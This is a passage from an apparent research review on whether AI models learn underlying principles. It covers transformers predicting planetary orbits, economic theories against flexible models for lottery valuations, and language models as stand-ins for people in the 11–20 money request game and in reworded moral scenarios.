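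The network was also at a disadvantage because a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier star. The network could hardly have worked out that mass from the positions, while the simple method used for comparison was given it. The two true forces from each test system reduce this disadvantage because they reveal the product of the two masses. Vafa and colleagues also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which visibly affect each other's paths. That network did no better on the probe, and the recovered formula was m₁ / eʳ. This force falls exponentially with distance instead of with the square of the distance, and the formula leaves out the second mass.

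Large language models are a different case because they have read about Newton's law many times. The team gave three leading models of mid-2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions at 450 moments and the true force at ten of them, then asked them to predict the force at the others. Most of the predictions were poor. The prompt called the forces "outcomes" and didn't mention force, so the models had to recognise for themselves that a law they could recite applied. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models may well do better.

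### Getting the law out with different training

The most informative follow-up, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), traces much of the failure to the way the first team had prepared the data. A transformer starts with no information about which bins are next to each other, so it has to learn from examples that bin 3,000 is close to bin 3,001. The original network had learned this only roughly, so it lacked the accurate positions it needed to calculate distances and, from those, forces.

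Liu and colleagues therefore gave their network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. At first, its small errors built up until the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the positions during training stopped this, and the network then predicted orbits better than one that used bins.

The network still didn't favour Newton's law. The researchers used a linear probe, which checks whether a weighted sum of a network's internal values matches some quantity of interest. When the network could use the last 100 positions, the probe recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). The network had learned to predict orbits from their elliptical shape, as Kepler did, rather than from the force of gravity.

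The researchers then cut the input to the last two positions. For short time steps Δt, Newton's laws imply that

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

The planet repeats its last step, with a correction for gravity. The acceleration is the force divided by the planet's mass, so computing the force helps a network limited to two positions predict the next one. With this limit, the results reversed, with an R² of about 0.999 for the force and only about 0.9 for the ellipse.

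So a transformer can learn to represent the force of gravity from orbits alone, and such networks are not bound to miss the principle that generates their data. However, the star's pull was the same in every simulated system, so the network could learn how force depends on distance but not on mass. The researchers also chose two positions because they already knew what Newton's equations look like.

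The network that fitted ellipses also predicted long stretches of orbit more accurately than the one that represented forces, because a curve through 100 points is less sensitive to noise. Choosing the more accurate network would therefore have meant choosing the one further from Newton's law. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would do better on situations unlike the training data.

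### Did fine-tuning erase the physics?

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) dispute the original result on different grounds. Fine-tuning changes a network's parameters, so a network might contain the right physics and lose it during the test. They repeated the orbit experiment and applied a linear probe to the unaltered network. Across 50 test sets outside the training range, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 for the fine-tuned network. A weighted sum of the raw positions reached only 0.45, so the network's training must have contributed to the probe's accuracy.

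Vafa and colleagues blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. After fine-tuning, the parts of the network that had changed most carried less information about speed and distance. This is a reasonable explanation for the poor force predictions in our solar system, which has only one star. It doesn't explain the strange formulas in the table, which came from fine-tuning on thousands of systems with stars of different masses.

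A probe's output can also correlate highly with force without following the law of gravity. When Internò and colleagues ran symbolic regression on their probe's output, the best formula combined 0.1/r² with a leftover term that they treat as noise. The formula has the correct 1/r² term but lacks the product of the masses. The probe also did badly on Venus, where the correlation fell to about 0.4.

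Both findings can be true. A network may contain information about force that a researcher can extract with the right tool, yet fail to use it on a new task. That failure matters more to people who use surrogates, because they see only the answers. But the fact that the information can be extracted is a good reason not to treat one failed fine-tuning attempt as proof that a model contains nothing useful.

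More recent work suggests that models in other areas can also perform well without learning the underlying principles. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) examines three systems that learn to control simple machines, such as a pole balanced on a cart, partly by predicting the effects of their actions. Two of the systems could earn high scores even when their internal predictions went wrong within a few steps. In one of these two, the researchers removed the components trained to earn rewards, so the system had to plan using only its predictions. Performance then dropped sharply where those predictions had been inaccurate.

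### From planets to people

According to MIT, Vafa hopes that models that pass such tests where the truth is known will deserve more trust where it isn't. That reasoning is hard to extend to surrogates, because a language model trained on human writing differs in almost every respect from a small network trained on coordinates. The orbit experiments show that a model can predict cases from the same source as its training data almost perfectly and still miss the principle behind them, even when that principle is one short equation and the data contain no measurement error. They don't show that surrogates lack the principles behind human behaviour.

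Researchers can't simply repeat the test on people, because the probe requires a list of the facts that make up the state, and nobody has an agreed list for a voter or a shopper. Another difficulty is that people sometimes answer differently when a pollster rephrases a question, whereas a planet moves the same way however an astronomer describes it. A surrogate that treats two wordings alike may therefore be making a mistake, and researchers can only find out by asking people.

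Liu and colleagues could push their network towards Newton's law because they knew which restriction to impose. No one knows the equivalent restriction for human decisions, so the same remedy isn't available. Researchers can still compare a flexible model with existing theories of behaviour, however imperfect, to see which predicts better in a new setting, as economists have done for choices between lotteries.

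## Lottery choices: economic theories against flexible models in new settings

Economists have long studied how people value lotteries, which are gambles with known prizes and odds. In a typical experiment, a lottery pays $10 with probability 1/2 and nothing otherwise. Each participant states their certainty equivalent, the sure amount they value as much as the lottery. The lottery pays $5 on average, but a cautious person might name $3.

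Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, used people's answers to questions about lotteries to test whether economic theories predict behaviour in new settings better than flexible models do. They gathered data on 44 groups of participants from 14 papers, one of which supplied 30 groups, each from a different country. Each group gave between 72 and 8,906 answers. They treat each group's data as a separate domain. Domains differ in their participants and often in their lotteries, since some studies offered only gains and others included losses.

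Unlike the orbit experiments, this test has no known generating principle to look for. The theories are only candidates for it.

### The competitors

The simplest theory in the test, expected utility, has one adjustable parameter. It assumes that each extra dollar is worth a little less to a person than the one before. For a moderately cautious person, the value of z dollars is zᵃ, where a lies between 0 and 1. If a lottery pays z₁ with probability p and z₂ otherwise, its certainty equivalent y satisfies

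yᵃ = p × z₁ᵃ + (1 − p) × z₂ᵃ

For someone who values the $10 lottery at $3, a is about 0.58, because 3^0.58 is half of 10^0.58.

Cumulative prospect theory adds the idea that people treat probabilities unevenly. It replaces p with a weight:

w(p) = δpᵞ / (δpᵞ + (1 − p)ᵞ)

With δ = 1 and γ = 0.5, a 5% chance gets a weight of 19% and a 95% chance gets a weight of 81%. The theory can therefore describe people who overrate unlikely outcomes and underrate nearly certain ones. Two more parameters set how quickly the value of money levels off for gains and for losses, for a total of four.

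The flexible models were a random forest and a kernel regression. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts lotteries into groups using yes-or-no questions, such as whether the larger prize is above $20, and predicts a single value for each group. Kernel regression bases its prediction for a new lottery on the lotteries in its training data, giving more weight to the most similar ones. Neither method includes assumptions about how people respond to risk.

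Prospect theory is flexible despite having few parameters. With all four, it can approximate most of the ways people might plausibly value two-prize lotteries. The theories differ from the other two methods mainly in that economists designed them for choices under risk, while the other two can be applied to almost any prediction problem.

### Measuring error in an unseen domain

Suppose a researcher fits a model to the data from a training domain T and obtains a prediction rule f. The transfer error is the rule's average squared error in a different domain d, the target:

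e(T, d) = (1/m) × Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

Here m is the number of answers in the target domain, xᵢ is a lottery and yᵢ is the certainty equivalent a participant gave for it. Andrews and colleagues report the square root, which is in dollars. If a rule predicts $4 and $7 where people answered $3 and $9, the squared errors are 1 and 4, their average is 2.5, and the reported error is $1.58.

Some domains are hard for any model to predict because the participants disagree with one another. The researchers therefore also calculate the transfer shortfall, which divides a model's transfer error by the lowest error any of the competing methods achieves when fitted to the target domain. A shortfall of 2 means the transferred model's error is twice that of the best method fitted to the target.

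To forecast the error in a domain that nobody has observed, the researchers trained each model on one domain and tested it on another, for all 44 × 43 = 1,892 ordered pairs. They then took the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of these errors. This range contains 90% of the observed errors, but the probability that it contains the error for a new domain is guaranteed only to be at least

0.9 × (44 − 1) / (44 + 1) = 0.86

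The correction comes from counting pairs of domains. A 45th domain would make 45 × 44 = 1,980 pairs, and the researchers have observed only 1,892 of them, or 43/45.

The guarantee assumes that training and target domains are drawn in the same way, as if from a single pool of experiments. Domains may differ in any way that nobody could have predicted in advance. A trend over time would violate the assumption, and so would running experiments only where effects are large.

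It is also doubtful whether 30 domains from one paper count as independent draws. Andrews and colleagues repeated the analysis with each of the 14 papers as a single domain, and the flexible models again transferred worse. They also allowed the target domain to come from a population with a different mix of domain types. Under the worst mix for each method, the upper end of prospect theory's errors was still below the random forest's.

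But changing the mix can't add a kind of experiment that wasn't in the first urn. Although the target domains were often new to the fitted model, the guarantee doesn't cover settings unlike any that economists have studied.

### Better within a domain, worse across domains

The researchers first tested each model on held-out answers from the same domain as its training data. Both flexible models beat both theories in 38 of the 44 domains, though not by much. On average, prospect theory's error was 1.06 times the random forest's, and expected utility's was 1.21 times the random forest's.

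Across domains, the order changed:

| Method | Transfer error in dollars (86% interval) | Transfer shortfall (86% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 2.56 to 16.41 | 1.04 to 2.14 |
| Prospect theory, four parameters | 2.46 to 15.99 | 1.02 to 2.62 |
| Random forest | 2.71 to 31.39 | 1.02 to 6.42 |
| Kernel regression | 2.75 to 33.62 | 1.02 to 5.33 |

The intervals start at nearly the same point, but those of the flexible models extend about twice as far in dollars. The random forest beat prospect theory in about 35% of the pairs, though rarely by much, and the two were close in many others. In the worst case, the random forest's error was more than 32 times as large as prospect theory's. The main benefit of the theory was that it reduced the risk of very bad predictions.

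Anyone who chose a model by its accuracy within one domain would usually have picked a flexible model, which was more likely to produce such failures in other domains. This supports the modest version of Lee's third premise, that success at interpolation doesn't guarantee success at extrapolation.

### Why the flexible models lost ground

An obvious explanation is overfitting. A flexible model might learn quirks of one group of people, such as a dislike of prize amounts that contain a particular digit, and wrongly apply them to another group.

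Andrews and colleagues checked this with the 30-country data, where nearly all the groups valued the same 28 lotteries. If quirks were the main problem, the flexible models should have transferred badly from country to country. Instead, all the methods had indistinguishable dollar errors.

The researchers then took the 24 lotteries that all 30 countries shared and made each one a domain, combining the answers from every country. A model had to learn from one lottery and predict another, and the theories' advantage was even larger than in the main test.

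The flexible models therefore did much worse when the lotteries changed, but only slightly worse when the people changed and the lotteries stayed the same. The paper illustrates this with the $10 lottery. Suppose one group values it at $3 and another at $4. A decision tree and expected utility, both fitted to the first group, predict $3 for the second, so both are off by $1. Now suppose a third group values a different lottery, which pays $20 with probability 1/10 and $10 otherwise, at $11. The tree was trained on only one value, so it predicts $3 again, although the lottery always pays at least $10. Expected utility, with its parameter a still at 0.58, predicts a little under $11.

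Training on one lottery is an extreme test, because a method with no assumptions about risk can then do little except repeat the answer it has seen. But the theories also transferred better than the flexible models after training on three or five lotteries, and the main data show the same pattern. In three of the 44 domains, the probabilities varied but the prizes did not. A simple rule fitted to the results predicts that the random forest's error will be 5.47 times prospect theory's after training on one of those three domains, and 1.43 times after training on any other.

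The gap narrowed when the researchers trained the models on three domains instead of one. The random forest's errors became much less variable, although the theories still did better.

### What a theory brings to a new sample

A theory's advantage has to come from its formula, its parameter values or both. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (Einsiedler, 2026) measured how well theories predict without fitting their parameters to the new data. It drew parameter values from a distribution based on earlier research and used them to predict how participants in a Swiss experiment valued lotteries. Prospect theory kept 66% of the predictive success it has when fitted to the sample, and expected utility kept 85%. Disappointment aversion, in which people dislike outcomes that fall short of their expectations, kept only 3%. A formula alone is therefore not enough, because some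 theories depend almost entirely on refitting.

Researchers can also combine the two approaches. In *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues fed quantities from a psychological model of risky choice into a machine-learning algorithm. The hybrid won an open competition to predict human choices and outperformed deep learning on large datasets. Language models used as stand-ins for people might benefit from a similar combination.

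### Adding language models to the comparison

The random forest in these tests received three numbers per lottery and, in the main analysis, data from a single domain. A language model has been trained on text about gambling, insurance, investment and the theories themselves. Few ordinary lotteries will be as new to it as they were to the forest, so the poor transfer of random forests is weak evidence that language models will fail too. A language model can also take on a new task from written instructions. Manning and Horton (2026) point out in *General Social Agents* that a conventional model trained on one game can't adapt to a game with a different format. They apply a statistical design much like that of Andrews and colleagues to newly invented games.

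The value of a language model's training varies widely between topics. In *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, Gao, Han and Liang (2026) estimated how many real observations a conventional algorithm needs to match a language model that had no data from the survey. The algorithm needed about 20 observations to predict Americans' hourly wages as well as the model did, and about 600 to predict whether they own their homes.

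*Could It Have Fit Anything?* (Fudenberg, Gao and You, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison on lotteries. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the average certainty equivalents for 25 lotteries and asked it to write a program that predicts such values. In one version the model wrote the program without running any code, and in the other it worked as an agent that could test its ideas on the data. The programs from both versions predicted held-out answers almost as well as TabPFN, a flexible model for tables of data, and so did prospect theory with only two free parameters.

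Fudenberg and colleagues then tested whether each method could fit almost any behaviour. They invented 100 artificial ways of valuing lotteries that obey only basic rules, such as never valuing a lottery above its top prize, and gave each method 100 examples of each. They measured each method's remaining error as a share of the error from predicting the lottery's average payout. This share was 0.58 for two-parameter prospect theory, 0.33 for the language model without code and 0.025 for the agent. The agent's good fit to the human data is therefore weaker evidence that it had found a principle, because it would also have fitted nearly any other behaviour.

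Yet on the human data the agent chose a formula from the same family as prospect theory in all ten trials, compared with 10% of the time on the artificial data. A language model can evidently select an economic theory when it suits the data, which a random forest can't do. The prompt made this easier by describing the task as a problem about choice under risk, whereas the prompt in the orbit test never mentioned force.

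This result doesn't show that language models transfer well. The data cover only one of the 44 groups, and the same 25 lotteries appeared in training and testing. Random forests also did about as well as the theories under that condition. The answers have been public for years, so the model may have seen them in training. The model also wrote a program to predict choices, whereas a surrogate answers as a person would.

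Economic models do not always do better, because their built-in structure helps only if it is roughly right for the behaviour in question. In a second experiment in the same paper, the researchers simulated shoppers choosing among 24 products and checked how well each method recovered the effect of one product's price on the sales of the others. The agent's error was 11% of a simple baseline's, compared with 27% to 42% for three standard economic models. The most elaborate of the three fitted market shares best but did worst on these price effects.

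Surrogates that answer lottery questions directly respond to wording as well as to prizes and odds, a problem that random forests given only the prizes and odds don't have. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) gave two older OpenAI models the age, gender, education and income of real participants and asked them to predict each person's choices. The predictions were less accurate in Chinese than in English, even though Chinese was closer to the participants' everyday language. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) described several economic decisions in dozens of ways without changing the payoffs. A model's behaviour under one description often failed to predict its behaviour under another.

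Lotteries are also a narrow sample of risky behaviour. In *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026), neither people's nor language models' lottery choices predicted the riskiness of the advice they preferred in realistic dilemmas, but their answers to survey questions about risk did. A theory that transfers well from one lottery to another may therefore be little help in predicting which advice someone will take about changing jobs.

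## The 11–20 money request game: a simple game the models had not memorised

When a language model does well on old lottery data, the results may have been in its training data. To reduce this risk, Gao and colleagues (*PNAS*, 2025) looked for a game that was easy to understand but too obscure for a model to have memorised. They chose the 11–20 money request game. *The 11–20 Money Request Game* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012) introduced it to measure how many steps ahead people think.

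### The rules and level-k reasoning

Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20, without knowing what the other will ask for. Each receives the amount they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other also gets a bonus of 20 shekels.

Asking for 20 guarantees 20 shekels, whatever the other player does. But a player who expects the other to ask for 20 can ask for 19 and receive 39. If the other player reasons the same way and asks for 19, the best request is 18, which pays 38. The same reasoning can continue down to 11. A player who guesses wrong gets only the amount requested, so each step down lowers the guaranteed payment by one shekel.

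Level-k reasoning is a theory of how people play games like this. A level-0 player ignores the other player and takes the obvious option, here 20. A level-1 player assumes that the other is at level 0 and asks for 19, a level-2 player assumes that the other is at level 1 and asks for 18, and in general a level-k player asks for 20 − k. Players don't have to be certain about each other. Suppose someone thinks that a share q of people will ask for 19 and the rest for 20. Asking for 18 then beats asking for 19 if

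18 + 20q > 19 + 20(1 − q)

which holds whenever q is above 52.5%.

Standard game theory makes a different prediction. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. No single request works here, because the best reply to any number above 11 is one shekel less, and the best reply to 11 is 20. Players have to mix their requests at random so that every request they use earns the same on average. Since 20 always earns 20, any other request x in the mix must satisfy

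x + 20 × P(x + 1) = 20

where P(x + 1) is the probability that the other player asks for x + 1. This gives 5% for 20, 10% for 19, 15% for 18, 20% for 17 and 25% for 16, which leaves 25% for 15.

Arad and Rubinstein tried the game on 108 economics undergraduates at Tel Aviv University who had not studied game theory. In equilibrium, half of them would have asked for 15 or 16, but only 7% did. The most common request was 17, closely followed by 18. Most students who chose 17, 18 or 19 explained their choice in level-k steps, while those who chose lower numbers often said they had guessed.

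Other students played one of two variants. In the cycle version, a player who asks for 20 also gets the bonus if the other player asks for 11, which makes 20 a more attractive starting point. In the costless version, 20 still pays 20, but every lower number pays 17 plus any bonus. Going down from 19 to 16 no longer costs anything, so this version tests whether people stop at 17 because going lower costs too much.

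| Request | Level | Equilibrium, basic game | People, basic game (108) | People, cycle version (72) | People, costless version (53) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 5% | 6% | 13% | 15% |
| 19 | 1 | 10% | 12% | 47% | 40% |
| 18 | 2 | 15% | 30% | 22% | 21% |
| 17 | 3 | 20% | 32% | 10% | 9% |
| 11 to 16 | 4 to 9 | 50% | 20% | 7% | 16% |

In both variants people took fewer steps, and 19 became the most popular request, so cost was evidently not what had stopped them at 17. Arad and Rubinstein infer that people rarely go further because they don't expect others to think more than two steps ahead.

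### Eight models, a thousand sessions each

In early 2024 Gao and colleagues gave the rules to eight models: GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet from Anthropic, and four of Meta's Llama models. Each model played the basic game in 1,000 separate sessions. The researchers then compared its requests with those of the 108 students using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are:

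JS = ½ Σ p × ln(p / m) + ½ Σ q × ln(q / m)

Here p is the share of people who made a given request, q is the share of the model's sessions with that request, m is the average of p and q, and each sum runs over all ten possible requests. The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical and about 0.69 if they have no request in common. GPT-4 asked for 19 in every session, while 12% of the students asked for 19, and the divergence was 0.50.

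The eight models' divergences from the human answers ranged from 0.39 to 0.56. To rule out chance, the researchers pooled the human and model answers and randomly relabelled them 10,000 times. Hardly any shuffles produced a divergence as large as the real one.

Nearly all the models mostly asked for 19 or 20, one to three steps short of the most common human choices. The exception, GPT-3.5, asked for 15.5 on average, and its answers varied more than the students' did. Newer and larger models were not reliably more like people, and GPT-4's answers diverged further from the students' than GPT-3.5's did. Answers also sometimes changed over time. Claude 3 Sonnet asked for 20 almost every time in April 2024, but for 19 almost every time when the team repeated the test in October.

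The variants tested whether the models changed their behaviour when people did. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus kept choosing 19. In the cycle version, GPT-3.5 shifted towards 12, far below the usual human choices. Claude 3 Sonnet moved from 20 towards 19, so it took more steps of reasoning in a version where people had taken fewer. In the costless version, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet both settled on 19.

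Gao and colleagues count the last result against the models because, they say, people's choices did not change significantly in the costless version. But the original paper reports that the share of people choosing 19 rose from 12% to 40%, and that the change among those who chose 17, 18 or 19 was statistically significant. GPT-3.5's choices therefore shifted in the same direction as people's, though much too far.

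A model that gives the same answer throughout can also seem to predict people better in some versions of a game than in others. Manning and Horton ran the game 1,000 times with GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, which asked for 19 in 87% of the sessions. It also answered 19 overwhelmingly in both variants. Yet its distance from the human choices, on a related measure, fell from 2.7 in the basic game to 0.93 in the costless version and 0.95 in the cycle version, because people's choices had moved towards 19. Testing only the variants would have made GPT-4o look like a much better surrogate.

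### Attempts to make the models more human

A model that predicts people poorly from a bare prompt might still do well with different instructions or added data. Gao and colleagues tried most of the methods then in use. The table gives the divergence from the 108 students for the two models on which they tried the most methods.

| What the researchers changed | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.42 |
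| Told the model it was a human player | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Told the model it was a rational player | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Gave the rules in Chinese | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Gave the rules in Spanish | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Gave the rules in German | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Asked for step-by-step reasoning | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Added worked examples choosing 18, 19 and 20 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Added worked examples choosing 11, 12 and 13 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
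| Supplied the original paper | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Fine-tuned on the human choices | 0.015 (GPT-4o) | 0.030 |

Assigning a role made no difference to GPT-4 and moved GPT-3.5's answers further from people's. Changing the language affected both models, even though the rules stayed the same. GPT-4 switched from 19 to 20 in Chinese, and GPT-3.5's average request ranged from 15.1 in Spanish to 18.1 in German. A researcher who tested a model in only one language might have mistaken those answers for its general behaviour.

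The team also tried phrases that other researchers had found to improve models' reasoning, such as telling the model to take a deep breath or that the task was important to the user's career. These hardly affected the largest models but changed how some small ones played. The deep-breath instruction cut the divergence of Llama 3 8b from 0.39 to 0.19, though its play was still easy to distinguish from that of people. Nothing about the phrase explains why it should make a model play more like the human participants.

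To test demographic personas, the researchers recruited another 143 people in the United States and recorded their age, gender, race, religion, education, income, employment and marital status. They then asked the models to answer as each person. The models' answers did not become more varied or more human. Manning and Horton find this unsurprising, since demographic details are a poor guide to how many steps ahead a person thinks. They got better results by describing levels of reasoning in the prompt instead, and then tested that method on new games derived from this one.

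Worked examples strongly affected the models' answers, mostly because the models followed them. Each prompt contained three sample answers with reasons. After examples of 18, 19 and 20, Claude 3 Opus asked for 17.1 on average, and after examples of 11, 12 and 13 it asked for 13.9. Because 17.1 is close to the most common human choice, a researcher who tried only the high examples could have concluded that the model now reasoned like a person. Gao and colleagues compare this to a demand effect, in which participants work out what the researcher wants and supply it.

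Giving the models the original paper helped much more. The paper includes the table of human choices, so the models no longer had to predict anything, yet both models' choices still differed clearly from people's. This may be partly because models that can state a distribution correctly do not always sample from it.

Fine-tuning brought the models closest to the students' choices. The researchers built a training set of 108 answers with the same distribution as those choices and wrote a reason for each answer based on the explanations in the paper. After training on these data, GPT-3.5 produced answers close to the human distribution but still distinguishable from it (p = 0.012). Only fine-tuned GPT-4o produced answers that could not be distinguished from the students'. Its p-value of 0.34 means that about a third of the random shuffles produced a divergence at least as large as the real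 one.

The model succeeded through recall, because it was trained on the same distribution that the researchers tested it against. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the result gives no indication of how GPT-4o would do in new situations. A sample of 108 people is also too small to reveal modest differences, so passing the test does not prove a perfect match.

The researchers also tested Centaur, the model fine-tuned on millions of human decisions, to see whether training on many other experiments had taught it something more general. Its answers varied more than GPT-4's, and its divergence was 0.20, about the same as GPT-3.5's with the original paper. But Centaur asked for 11 in more than a tenth of its sessions, compared with 4% of people, and it asked for 17, the most common human choice, in no more than a tenth. Broad training on human decisions had brought it closer to people, but it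 still did not play this game as they do.

### The recall check

Earlier studies had found that language models reasoned at least as deeply as people in the beauty contest, a much better-known game. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If everyone else picks at random, the average is about 50 and the best guess is about 33. If everyone else picks 33, the best guess is about 22. Repeating this reasoning leads to 0, the Nash equilibrium.

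The beauty contest and the 11–20 game both measure level-k reasoning, so Gao and colleagues tried to find out why models did so much worse in the 11–20 game. They asked each model 100 times to state the instructions for each game. The models stated the rules of the beauty contest correctly 75–100% of the time. For the 11–20 game, Claude 3 Sonnet was correct about 3% of the time, and the other models were never correct.

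The difference suggests that the earlier successes came from recall. Textbooks and papers explain the beauty contest's solution and how people usually play, so a model trained on this material can give a sophisticated answer without working it out. It can't rely on recall in a game it hasn't memorised.

But the check doesn't prove this. A model may have learned from a paper about a game even if it can't recite the rules on request, and Arad and Rubinstein's paper had been available for over a decade. The games also differ in structure as well as fame. Repeated reasoning in the beauty contest leads to a single number, while in the 11–20 game it eventually circles back to 20. A model that is good at calculating might therefore do better in the beauty contest even if it had never seen either game.

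Changing a famous game is a better way to separate recall from reasoning. In *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Kader and Lee (2024) raised the target in the beauty contest from two-thirds of the average to four-thirds, so that the reasoning leads up to 100 instead of down to 0. Their estimate of the average number of reasoning steps behind each model's answers fell from 4.4 to about 1 for OpenAI's o1-preview and from 4 to 0 for Claude Sonnet 4, although both models answered questions about the changed rules correctly. Kader and Lee think this is probably because models have mostly seen versions in which the numbers go down. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) cites similar evidence from a study in which models kept playing the well-known strategy after researchers changed the payoffs and therefore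 the equilibrium.

Kader and Lee estimated that people reasoned less than half a step deep in both versions of the beauty contest. The models had been far more sophisticated than people in the famous version, which is a fault in a stand-in for people. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a comparison of fifteen studies of strategic games, includes another study in which models played the beauty contest closer to equilibrium than people did. The earlier results may therefore show that models have learned the textbook solution, but are weak evidence that models can predict what people will choose.

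### Misread rules and a small benchmark

Some models in the original study gave answers that misstated how the game works. When Gao and colleagues asked for reasons, GPT-3.5 justified requesting 16 by wrongly stating that the resulting 36 shekels were the most a player could receive. Both Claude models sometimes gave the bonus to the player who asked for one shekel more instead of one less, and so did Centaur. Claude 3 Opus also cited fairness as a reason to request 20, possibly because it was trained to be a considerate assistant.

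A model that misreads the rules is in effect answering a question about a different game, so its error is not a failure to extrapolate. The prediction still misleads anyone who relies on it, but a model that reads better might avoid the error without knowing more about people. A model's stated reasons are also uncertain evidence of how it reached its answer. For example, GPT-4 said it chose 19 to avoid losses, but it did not go lower in the costless version, where doing so was free.

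The human benchmark has weaknesses too. Only 108 students played, so the 32% share choosing 17 has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, which is too wide to establish that 17 is more popular than 18. The 143 Americans took fewer steps of reasoning than the students, so the typical choice probably differs between populations. Level-k reasoning also may not be the right account of how people play. In *Explaining Behavior in the "11-20" Game*, Choo and Kaplan (2014) repeated the experiment with people and added two variants that kept the equilibrium but changed the level-k predictions. Those predictions did not hold consistently across the versions.

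These are good reasons not to treat 17 as the correct answer. But a model that asks for 19 in every session still matches people poorly, because sampling error could not plausibly explain why the people's choices varied so much and the model's did not. The benchmark is good enough to show that most of the models failed, though it is too small to establish that fine-tuned GPT-4o fully succeeded.

### Newer models

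All eight original models are now more than two years old, and AI companies have since trained models to reason at length before they answer. Kader and Lee also ran the basic 11–20 game, with 100 answers from each of six models. Three were reasoning models: o1-preview, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. All six correctly answered questions about the rules and the best reply to a given request, so misunderstanding the game can't fully explain their choices.

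Only the Gemini reasoning model matched or exceeded the students' depth of reasoning. The other five showed little reasoning beyond level 1, and many answers from o1-preview and Claude Sonnet 4 looked either random or like level 0. A second estimation method, which assumes that players expect others to reason at a mixture of lower levels, put every model at 1.2 steps or fewer, compared with 3.1 for people. None of the six reproduced the distribution of human choices. Better reasoning had helped in the beauty contest, but it did not produce a reliable stand-in for people in this less familiar game.

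More capable models may be worse at reproducing the variety in how people play. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reviews several studies which found that more capable models give less varied answers. In a group of people, some play safe, some think two or three steps ahead and some guess, so a model that always gives its single best answer can't represent them all.

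Zhang and Sarkar tested four 2026 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on an altered version of the game. Players ask for 50 to 70, and the bonus is 24 for asking for exactly two less than the other player but only 8 for asking for one less. A model that had memorised the original advice to go one lower would choose badly. When the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasoned, the models usually worked out the right reply, even against opponents who reasoned many levels deep. When they had to infer the opponent's level from 30 past moves, they became much less accurate. In most of their errors, they misjudged how many steps the opponent would take but correctly calculated the best reply to that guess.

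Zhang and Sarkar did not compare the models with people, so their results don't show whether current models would choose as Arad and Rubinstein's students did. The results do suggest that such models are less likely to fail by misunderstanding the rules. To predict people's choices in this game, a surrogate also needs information about how far people reason before they stop, and it can't deduce that from the rules, however well it reasons.

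## Moral scenarios with a few words changed

Researchers can also test for recall by changing a few words in questions that a model answers much as people do. Moral judgments suit this test because a model's ratings closely matched people's in an early study, *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to rate the morality of 464 short scenarios, such as stealing a parking space or saving someone from an oncoming car. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with people's average ratings. The match was nearly as close for men, women and different age groups separately.

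The researchers called the finding "just one anecdote", but one of them, the psychologist Kurt Gray, wondered in Axios' *Social scientists look to AI models to study human behavior* (2023) whether researchers would still need to test people if GPT gave the same answers.

### What a match on published scenarios can show

All 464 scenarios came from five published papers, so the model's training data might have included them, and perhaps their ratings. The team checked that GPT-3.5 had not memorised the scenarios. But even if a particular sentence about a stolen parking space was not in the training data, many complaints about stolen parking spaces probably were, so the model can repeat the usual verdict without taking the details of the case into account.

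Dillion and colleagues suggested that the match was also close because moral judgments depend heavily on features that are easy to find in a text, such as whether someone acted on purpose, caused damage or had a vulnerable victim. GPT-3.5 did worse where intuitions conflict. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, for example, but the model did not.

A model's ratings would correlate highly with people's on these scenarios whether the model remembered people's ratings, repeated familiar opinions or understood how people judge. Lin (2024), in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, calls it a fallacy to conclude from matching answers that people and models reach them in the same way. To tell the three explanations apart, researchers need scenarios for which each explanation predicts different ratings.

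### Thirty pairs of scenarios

Schröder and colleagues took 30 of the published scenarios and wrote a second version of each that kept most of the words but changed the meaning. They recruited Americans online and randomly assigned each person to rate either the originals or the reworded versions, from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). After they dropped those who failed an attention check, 374 raters remained. GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70b and Centaur (a fine-tuned version of that Llama model) rated both versions ten times.

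One original scenario reads "Person X worked on a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners". The new version changes only "wrongfully" to "rightfully". Campaigning to free prisoners still sounds admirable, but the prisoners are now guilty. To rate the new version as people do, a model has to infer from that one word that the campaign would undo a deserved punishment instead of an injustice, and give this more weight than the favourable wording of the rest of the sentence.

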